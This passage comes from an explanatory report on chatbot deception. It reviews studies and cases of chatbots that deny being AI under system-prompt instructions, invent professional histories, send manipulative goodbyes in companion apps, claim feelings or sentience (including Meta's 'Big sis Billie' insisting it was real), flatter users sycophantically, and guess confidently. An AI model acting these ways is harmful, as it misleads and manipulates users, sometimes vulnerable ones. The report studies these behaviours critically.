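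The text models' rates of disclosing that they were AI ranged from 8% to 92% of their answers. The range for speech was 10% to 57%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate in text, and Google's models were among the lowest in both formats. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of its answers, while the later GPT-5.1 did so in 86%. That difference suggests developers can change this behaviour a great deal through training.

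Evasive answers also counted as failures to disclose, so a disclosure rate of 8% doesn't mean that a model claimed to be human the other 92% of the time. Not every failure misleads someone, either, since a person who has chosen to role-play with an AI companion may want it to stay in character. But if that person has really begun to wonder whether they are talking to a human, the question becomes serious.

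The wording of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did. Wording accounted for 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, compared with 18% and 10% for the model. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to disclose that it was an AI more than half the time when asked some of the questions. The language of the conversation hardly mattered, but models disclosed much less often in scenarios about deliberate deception than in customer service. People were also least likely to ask in the deception scenarios.

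The researchers then took the three best models in each format and varied the system prompt.

| System prompt | Share of answers that disclosed |
|---|---|
| No role or scenario | 75–91% |
| A role, with no mention of disclosure | 52–78% |
| A role, plus one sentence forbidding disclosure | 3–27% |

Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI nearly 90% of the time when given no role, but under 5% of the time when explicitly told not to. A softer instruction to stay in character lowered disclosure rates by a smaller amount. Longer conversations had no consistent effect. After 20 exchanges, the same model might disclose more often on one subject and less often on another.

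These rates bear on the dispute about intention. A company that forbids disclosure clearly intends users to think the chatbot is human, but disclosure rates also fell when the system prompt only described a job. A company's chatbot can therefore sometimes deny being a chatbot even though nobody there considered the matter. Disclosure laws in Europe and California, and proposals to build disclosure into the models themselves, have to deal with both situations.

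If a chatbot tells a user it is an AI, that is good evidence, because a human agent has little reason to claim to be one. A denial is very weak evidence, since whoever deploys the chatbot can make it deny being an AI by adding a sentence to the system prompt. This matters more as synthetic voices improve. *REALITYTEST* cites research in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only 60% of the time.

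### Chatbots in professional roles

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may never think to ask whether it is human, but might well ask how it knows what it is telling them. Diep (2025) tested whether chatbots reveal that they are machines when asked this kind of question, in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*.

Diep tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each played a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner and a classical musician. For comparison, each also ran once with no role and once as an ordinary AI assistant. Each model had 50 conversations in each of these six conditions and answered four questions per conversation about its knowledge, reasoning and limits, for a total of 19,200 answers. An answer counted as disclosure if it acknowledged, even indirectly, that the model was an AI, for example by mentioning the model's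 training or lack of human experience.

The models disclosed that they were AI in more than 99% of their answers when they had no role or the role of an AI assistant. In professional roles, they did so in 36.2% of answers on average.

| Role | Share of answers that disclosed |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| No role | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
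| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The first question was how the chatbot had acquired its knowledge. Chatbots playing a neurosurgeon disclosed that they were AI in only 3.8% of their answers to it. In one conversation, the chatbot made up a history of medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

The models were following instructions. The neurosurgeon's system prompt specified 25 years of experience at leading hospitals, so an honest account of where the knowledge came from would have contradicted it. The 3.8% therefore shouldn't be read as a rate for medical chatbots in general. The comparison between professions is also unreliable, because the financial adviser's prompt described a less elaborate career. Still, a patient who reads about the residency could be misled, because the patient doesn't see the system prompt.

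Diep also changed the neurosurgeon persona's instructions. Adding a sentence that told the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Telling the model that it was role-playing lowered disclosure to 12.4%, possibly because the model treated the exchange as fiction.

With the specific sentence, twelve of the sixteen models improved by more than ten percentage points, but at least one got worse. Larger models weren't reliably more open than smaller ones. A company that wants its chatbot to be honest about what it is therefore has to test the model it plans to use with the instructions it plans to give it.

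### Romance scams

Criminals have the most to gain from hiding that a chatbot is a machine. In romance-baiting scams, workers befriend strangers by text over weeks or months, often posing as possible romantic partners, and then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Criminal groups run many of these operations from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, and many of the workers are trafficking victims.

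For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations and five victims of the scams. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust. That work consists mostly of sending scripted text messages, which a language model could plausibly write.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies. No interviewee described a scam that ran without people. Insiders attributed this mainly to cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. Senior staff also reserved for themselves the final stage, in which the victim hands over money.

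At the time of the interviews, the typical victim was still writing to a human fraudster, who lied about who they were and used a machine to help with the wording.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could take over the trust-building. They told volunteers that they would chat with two people over seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, but one of the two was a language model posing as a person. The ethics board had approved the deception, the conversations stayed platonic, and the researchers told everyone the truth at the end.

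The 22 people who finished trusted the model more, on average, than they trusted the human partner. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model's request succeeded with 46% of them (about ten people) and the human's with 18% (about four).

A difference of six people is weak evidence that machines are better at this than scammers. The participants came mainly from a university and its contacts, and ten others had dropped out. The human partners were university employees who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their working day, whereas a real scammer has months of practice and may face violence for missing a target. The model recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some participants may just have preferred the productivity app. Nobody risked any money, either. The experiment does establish the narrower point that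 a model could keep up a week-long friendship with people who had no reason to suspect it.

Some participants had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them eventually decided that the partner was human. One participant asked whether the partner was using AI to write his replies, and accepted his explanation that he was typing between work projects.

When the researchers revealed that one of the partners was a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, since people tend to reinterpret earlier oddities once they know the truth. Hindsight can explain why the answer felt obvious, but for so many participants to pick the right partner, the clues must have been there all week. Most participants apparently had no reason to put them together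 until someone raised the possibility of a machine.

The researchers also asked each model from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. The models had instructions to pass as human, and none admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts. That is lower than the 3% to 27% disclosure rates the UK institute measured with different models and a simpler instruction.

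Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that, over four years, criminals laundered more than $75 billion in cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams. The estimate doesn't separate out the losses that AI made possible. Those losses are hard to count from victims' reports, because victims rarely learn who or what wrote the messages.

### The experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on people who had not volunteered, the users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Over several months in late 2024 and early 2025, accounts run by the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that language models had written them.

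Some of the accounts posed as people whose background was relevant to the argument, including a male rape survivor, a counsellor for abuse victims and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers also had a model guess the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that it could adapt the argument to that user.

The researchers measured how often the comments earned a delta. Their draft paper reported rates three to six times those of human commenters, but they never published the final version, so the figure has not had the scrutiny it needs. Deltas are also a rough measure, since a user may award one out of politeness or for a small concession.

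The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and they told their members in April 2025. They objected that nobody had consented, that the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and that the accounts had invented traumatic experiences to win arguments. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

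The researchers replied that a person had checked each comment before it was posted, and that the experiment could not have worked if users had known about it. The second point has some merit, because people who expect a machine behave differently, as the romance-scam experiment suggests. But the need to hide the machine doesn't explain why the researchers needed a fictional rape survivor. The invented histories also made the results harder to interpret, because a user who awarded a delta may have found the argument convincing or may have deferred to someone who seemed to have personal experience of the issue.

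## Do chatbots lead people to believe that they feel or care?

Someone who downloads a companion chatbot usually knows that it is a machine, so asking "Are you a bot?" would tell them nothing new. But they may still come to believe that it likes them, misses them or suffers when they leave. People also turn to ordinary assistants for company. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Those who had were much more likely to have used general chatbots such as ChatGPT than products built for companionship.

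### Why people treat machines socially

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford had people work with a computer and then rate how well it had done. People gave higher ratings when the computer they had used asked for them than when they answered on a different machine, much as they might go easier on a colleague to his face. Experiments like this led to the "computers are social actors" theory, which holds that people tend to treat computers and other technologies like social actors (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*). People can be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings.

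Chatbots give far more social cues than computers did in the 1990s. A chatbot may have a name, a face and a voice. If it stores earlier conversations, it can ask how yesterday's job interview went, at any hour and without showing impatience. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, compares companion chatbots with other things people become attached to. A pet responds to its owner but can't discuss a bad day, a celebrity seems to have a rich inner life but doesn't write back, and a friend isn't always available. A companion chatbot appears to offer understanding, approval and constant availability together.

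A chatbot can also appear to need something from the user. De Freitas argues that this engages people's urge to look after others, so leaving the conversation means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems distressed.

A model can learn phrases such as "I missed you" from human writing. But companies choose a chatbot's name, picture and voice, decide whether it keeps a memory, and can train the model to talk about feelings more or less often.

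### What human-like design changes

People readily describe a chatbot as conscious, at least on a questionnaire. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. The researchers told them it was a chatbot, and instructed the chatbot not to pretend to be human or claim human characteristics. Afterwards, 75% rated it as conscious and 78% as empathetic.

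Probably fewer than three quarters of these people really thought GPT-4o had experiences. The researchers also asked them an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed and more than a fifth mentioned the speed of the replies, but fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness. Some may have used "conscious" to mean that the chatbot kept track of what they said. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically investigated what states of mind people are expressing when they call a chatbot conscious.

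In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's design. The most human-like version had a name, a human emoji and uneven response times, wrote in a warm, informal style, and asked friendly follow-up questions. Participants rated it about 0.4 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the plainest version, but not significantly more conscious.

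The results look different after a month. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal calculations of Meta's Llama 3.1 to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have lived experience. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one version each and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

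At the end, people who had talked to the warm versions rated AI 11 points higher on a 100-point scale for how conscious it *seems* than people who had talked to the cold versions. They scored 5 points higher on the belief that AI *is* conscious and feels things such as pleasure and pain. Among another 1,506 people who had a single conversation, there was no detectable difference in this belief between the warm and cold groups a month later.

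This experiment is the best evidence that design can change what people believe about a machine's inner life, because it assigned participants to versions at random. The effect was modest, though, and most participants still thought that AI was not truly conscious. Because the experiment compared warm versions with cold ones, part of the gap may come from the cold versions making people more sceptical than they would otherwise have been. The researchers estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was mildly warm on the same scale.

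Making a chatbot warmer doesn't always make people like it more. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm versions were the most appealing and that the warmest put some people off. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people who read simulated conversations liked and trusted a chatbot less when it behaved like a companion. However, they were reading somebody else's conversation, and affectionate messages can be embarrassing to read when they are addressed to another person.

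### What happens when a user says goodbye

Companies that run companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and paid extras, so they have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded when a user tried to leave. A language model playing the user exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

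| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no extras at the time. The business model can't be the whole explanation for the difference, because Chai carried advertising and sold extras but had a much lower rate than PolyBuzz.

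Many of the manipulative replies made no claim about feelings. The most common kind told users they were leaving too soon, which a human friend might also say. About a fifth suggested that the chatbot would be hurt if the user left. The five apps gave replies of this kind to roughly 8% of all goodbyes, and this figure is the most relevant to deception about inner states.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and choose a farewell message, and Jessie then sent one of six replies. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When Jessie wrote that it existed solely for them and needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages. The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing",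 after which they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but guilt did not. That gives little support to De Freitas's idea that people stay to look after the machine. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and guilt may take a longer relationship to develop.

Pleading also makes people more inclined to quit the app. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these goodbyes and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 70 out of 100 for the reply in which the chatbot claimed to need the user, 46 for a neutral reply and 43 for the teaser. A company that only wanted a few more minutes of attention would do better with teasers.

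Claims of feeling may benefit companies more over months, by making people attached. In research that De Freitas reviews, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked it below all their human relationships. People choose Replika because they want a companion, so its design can't explain the whole difference. But in Kirk and colleagues' randomised trial, people who talked to the warm versions also felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future.

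### Do companion chatbots make people less lonely?

Some false beliefs about a chatbot might seem acceptable if it comforts lonely people, and there is good evidence that chatbots do this in the short term. De Freitas describes experiments, some of them his own, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube videos did. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard. Over a week, each day's conversation brought relief again, but the effect did not build up. In a separate experiment, texting every day with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

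Longer trials have found little lasting benefit. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Within the Replika group, people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships. These correlations don't show that seeing the chatbot as human-like caused the effects.

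The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could account for either change.

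Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but participants chose for themselves whether to use ChatGPT for longer, so someone having a bad month may have talked to it more.

For a given amount of daily use, people who used the engaging voice, the most human-like version, were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. But they also used the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, and longer use was associated with worse outcomes. The engaging voice might therefore do harm by increasing use, which a comparison at equal usage would not show.

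In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm versions of the chatbot improved people's mood a little after each conversation, but the boost shrank over the month, and their emotional and social health was no better at the end. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time while becoming sadder to part from it.

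All these participants were recruits following a schedule. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead surveyed 1,182 existing Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who remained heavily engaged with chatbots reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company, but they measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use. People who had lost touch with friends may therefore have turned to chatbots afterwards. The effect through reduced human contact was also tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being per standard deviation of chatbot use.

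For most people, a few minutes a day with a chatbot seems to bring brief comfort and no large lasting benefit or harm. These trials don't show whether the comfort depends on a false belief. A person can feel heard because the replies do fit what they said, or because they think somebody on the other end cares. If the second reason matters most, a chatbot that was frank about itself would be less comforting.

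### Big sis Billie

Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a woman he had met on Facebook Messenger, who was in fact "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. He had suffered a stroke years earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, draws on the full transcript, which his family supplied.

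The chatbot told Wongbandue that it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love" and proposed meeting in person. He repeatedly asked whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him an address in New York and a door code. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

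The transcript shows what the chatbot wrote. Together with the fact that Wongbandue set off to visit, it is strong evidence that he believed the chatbot. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not said it was real. It is harder to blame the chatbot for his fall, which could have happened on another errand, but he would not have made this trip without the invitation.

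Meta put the letters "AI" in small type under the chatbot's name and opened the conversation with a warning that AI had generated the messages, but the first few messages pushed the warning off the screen. The profile also had a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that an account is authentic.

Meta declined to comment on Wongbandue's death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real. It confirmed that an internal rulebook obtained by Reuters was genuine. The rulebook, more than 200 pages long, did not bar chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings. After Reuters asked about it, Meta removed passages that permitted romantic role-play with children but kept the rules allowing it with adults. Two people told Reuters that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had earlier complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Four months after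 the death, a Reuters reporter found that Meta's personas were still claiming to be real.

In this case, the chatbot deceived the man about both its identity and its feelings, and each deception made the other more believable. Its talk of blushing made it seem more like a real woman, and a real woman could plausibly have fallen for him.

### The lawsuits over users' deaths

Several families have sued AI companies after a relative's suicide. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, Megan Garcia alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character caused the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Character.AI declined to comment on the suit to Reuters, but said it prominently tells users that its characters aren't real people and has safeguards for children. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

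In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT became his confidant and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. Even if the parents are right, the case is mainly about how ChatGPT responded to a boy in danger. He could have relied on its replies without believing it had feelings.

In *Gavalas v. Google* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, claimed to be conscious. Google says that Gemini repeatedly stated that it was an AI. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can say that it is an AI and also claim to be conscious. If a user has come to believe that an AI can be conscious, a reminder that the chatbot is an AI does not correct that belief.

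*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The researchers sorted the messages with a language model, which agreed with human judges 78% of the time on a sample checked by hand. The chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

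After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about four times as likely as usual to claim or imply that it was sentient within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than 50% longer after such a claim than after other messages. The claims may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted more of them.

One participant came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide against it, wrote of having to kill the company's employees, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The researchers sought out people who had been harmed, so their figures don't show how common any of this is. The logs also can't show how these people would have fared without a chatbot. They do show that someone can act on a belief about a machine's feelings in ways much more serious than staying online too long.

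### Do users know and play along?

The usual objection is that such people are exceptions, and that most users know what they are talking to. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh offers a theory that fits this objection. He compares illusions created by technology with stage magic, in which the audience helps the magician create the illusion rather than simply being given a false belief. By this account, a woman who asks her companion chatbot how its day was is helping to create the illusion, and it would be patronising to correct her.

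Many users doubt that chatbots feel or care. When Jessie pleaded with one participant in the experiment to stay, the participant replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". In Kirk and colleagues' trial, most people still doubted that AI was conscious after a month of daily conversation.

It does not describe Wongbandue, who never asked for romantic role-play and tried to step outside the conversation by asking whether Billie was real. He deserved a straight answer, but the chatbot stayed in character. The setting also made the fiction less obvious than a theatre's stage and curtain do, because Billie's messages appeared in his inbox just above those from his family and friends.

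People who start by playing along with a chatbot can also gradually come to believe that it feels or cares, as Carli warned, and they may never notice the change. The shift in beliefs over a month in Kirk and colleagues' trial gives Carli's warning some experimental support. In Moore and colleagues' logs, chatbots' claims of sentience were more common in longer conversations.

Other people presumably know that they are using an app but still respond to it socially or emotionally. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing after one of Jessie's manipulative goodbyes. In 43% of them, the participant was polite about leaving, and one reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology they were asked about, but less than the loss of a pet.

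If people held no false belief, then nobody deceived them, and Coeckelbergh's account still holds. A company can still exploit their politeness, which would be manipulation. But beliefs about whether a chatbot has feelings are often less definite than beliefs about train times. A person might say in a survey that a chatbot feels nothing and still put off deleting it because doing so seems cruel.

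A company can't easily tell which users believe its chatbot has feelings. The same "Please don't leave, I need you!" may reach one person who laughs at it, another who finds it touching as fiction, and a third who believes it. The first two are playing along, but that doesn't excuse misleading the third.

### What if a chatbot could have feelings?

A different kind of sceptic might ask how anyone knows that chatbots' claims to feel or care are false. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a field dominated by uncertainty. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* notes wide agreement among experts that current chatbots aren't conscious, but cites others who consider the evidence inconclusive. If the question is open, the claim "I have feelings" may be unsupported but not proven false.

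Even so, a chatbot's statement that it is sad can mislead people about how much evidence it provides. When a friend says she is sad, her words are evidence partly because she probably wouldn't say so if she weren't. A chatbot may say it is sad because its system prompt describes a sensitive character. Kirk and colleagues could make the same model profess more or less emotion by changing one setting, and there is no good reason to think its feelings, if it had any, rose and fell with that setting.

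Many chatbot claims of feeling also include details that are false whether or not the chatbot is conscious. Big sis Billie claimed to be blushing, but it had no face. "I exist solely for you" is false when the model is talking to thousands of other people.

Care also involves more than a feeling. You can expect someone who cares about you to notice if you disappear for a week, and to put your interests ahead of their employer's sales. A chatbot's affectionate words don't commit anyone to doing either, and the company can change or withdraw the character at any time. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions, some users wrote about it as a bereavement.

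Nobody knows whether chatbots have feelings, which is also a reason not to train them to insist that they have none. It would be more accurate for a chatbot to say that there is no good evidence that it has feelings, and that its own statements about them can't settle the question.

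## Do chatbots mislead people about facts, qualifications and their own actions?

People can usually check a chatbot's claims about a date, a licence number or a support ticket it says it opened, unlike its claims about having feelings. When a checkable claim is false, people often say that the chatbot lied or "hallucinated", but both words cover false statements with different causes. A chatbot may make a plain error, present a guess as knowledge, or agree with a user's false belief. It may also make a false statement that serves a goal, such as reporting a job as finished so that a customer leaves satisfied. Whether any of these is deception depends on whether it regularly causes false beliefs and serves some end other than the truth.

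### Plain errors

A language model learns most of its facts from text that people wrote before its training ended. If a tax rule changed afterwards, the model may describe the old rule unless it looks up the new one. If the text rarely mentioned a small town's mayor, the model may confuse her with somebody else. Errors like these can be expensive, as when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds. But they aren't deception, because they don't serve any goal.

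Popular myths are a harder case, because a model may repeat them regularly. Park and colleagues count imitating common falsehoods as deceptive behaviour, which seems too broad. A model repeats the myth about knuckle-cracking because many people wrote it down, and it would do so even if no user had ever believed it. The case would be different if reviewers who believed the myth had marked down correct answers during training, because their false belief would help explain why the model kept repeating it.

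Users apply the word "deceptive" even more widely. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States about deceptive replies they had received from ChatGPT. Participants chose one or more kinds of deception from a list the researchers had written.

| Kind of reply | People who reported it |
|---|---|
| Over-simplification | 118 (54%) |
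| Outdated information | 104 (47%) |
| Factual inaccuracies | 87 (40%) |
| Misleading implications | 59 (27%) |
| Fabricated stories | 36 (16%) |

The paper's text gives 42.27% for outdated information, but 104 out of 220 is 47.27%.

These figures don't show how many ChatGPT users encounter deception, because the researchers surveyed only people who said they had already experienced it. The survey also misses every falsehood that people didn't notice, and those matter most here because people stop believing a statement once they notice it is false.

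The two most common complaints, simplified answers and outdated information, are also the least convincing examples of deception. A simplified answer can mislead someone, for instance by leaving out a drug's side effects, but often the user just wanted more detail. One interviewee, a university lecturer, complained that ChatGPT wouldn't write the content of a lecture. Outdated information is usually a mistake, although it comes closer to deception if the chatbot regularly presents old facts as current. Fabrication, the least common of the five complaints, is the most convincing example. Another interviewee asked for leading figures in marketing and received a list that mixed real people with invented ones.

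Zhan and colleagues call all of this deception because they use Natale's concept of banal deception, which doesn't require intent. But nine of the 12 users they interviewed in early 2024 stressed that ChatGPT doesn't deceive anyone on purpose, and one said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." None of the 12 had suffered serious consequences. In the survey, 54% carried on using ChatGPT after a deceptive reply, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

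### Confident guesses

The invented marketing experts are typical of what happens when a model lacks an answer. It can always produce a plausible name, and the way developers score models can reward it for doing so. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. Training that raises scores on such tests will encourage guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and the model would do better to admit that it didn't know. Human reviewers can also encourage guessing if they prefer confident replies and don't check them.

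A model that often guesses when it doesn't know the answer can still be right most of the time. Suppose it answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on half of the other 30 and declines to answer the rest. Of its 85 answers, 15 are false, or about 18%. A model that refused to answer anything would never guess, so a low rate of guessing is only impressive if the model also gets many answers right.

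A confident guess can cause two false beliefs. If a chatbot writes that the last ferry leaves at 6.40, the traveller may be wrong about the time and also wrong to think the chatbot had some basis for it. Whether this is deception depends partly on how the chatbot came to guess confidently. If reviewers rewarded confident guesses because the confidence persuaded them, their false beliefs helped to reinforce the habit, and this is a fairly clear case of deception. If the habit came from an automatic test that gives credit for lucky guesses, it may mislead just as many travellers, but nobody's false beliefs helped to produce it. Park and colleagues' looser definition would probably cover both cases, since a high test score is an end other than the truth. A user who sees only the answer can't tell which kind of training produced it.

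### Telling users that they are right

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Training can produce it directly, because people tend to like replies that support them and developers train models on those preferences.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in *Science*, measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of messages:

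- On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

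The paper's headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure looks like the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a difference in percentage points, not evidence that models affirmed users about one and a half times as often. On the advice questions, models affirmed users more than twice as often as humans did, with rates of roughly 87% and 39%.

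The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies counted towards the rate, and only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts. If 47% of those 1,432 were endorsements, then about one in ten of all its replies about harmful acts openly approved of them, which is still a lot for acts such as forgery but far less than half. The human figure of 0% on the Reddit posts also needs care, because the researchers picked posts on which the forum's verdict had gone against the writer. Individual readers were presumably more divided. Cheng and colleagues report that their results held up when they used other human judges.

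They then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, 1,605 Americans each imagined themselves in one of four disputes, in a role that most people had judged to be in the wrong, and then read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who used the other version, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had read support.

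The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore measure the difference between hearing "you were right" and hearing "you were wrong", and some of that difference may come from the criticism making people more contrite. The experiments also recorded only what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised.

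The imagined disputes are better evidence about deception, because people had at least broadly agreed that the participant was wrong. In the real quarrels, the chatbot and the researchers heard only one side, and some of the people it supported may have been right. But even they could be mistaken about how much weight to give its support. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", although it would have backed almost anyone. In one of the experiments, the effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't make it less influential.

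Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. A developer who trains on ratings like these will preserve the flattery because it convinces people. This meets even the stricter test for deception, because the false belief helps to explain why the misleading reply stays in use. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem. They may be a bit too pessimistic, since OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality in 2025 after complaints that it had become too sycophantic. But that case was extreme enough for many users to notice, and milder flattery is easier to miss.

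### Friendlier models make more mistakes

Companies also train chatbots to sound warm, which can change people's beliefs about whether a machine has feelings. Warmth seems to affect accuracy too. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, then compared them with the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

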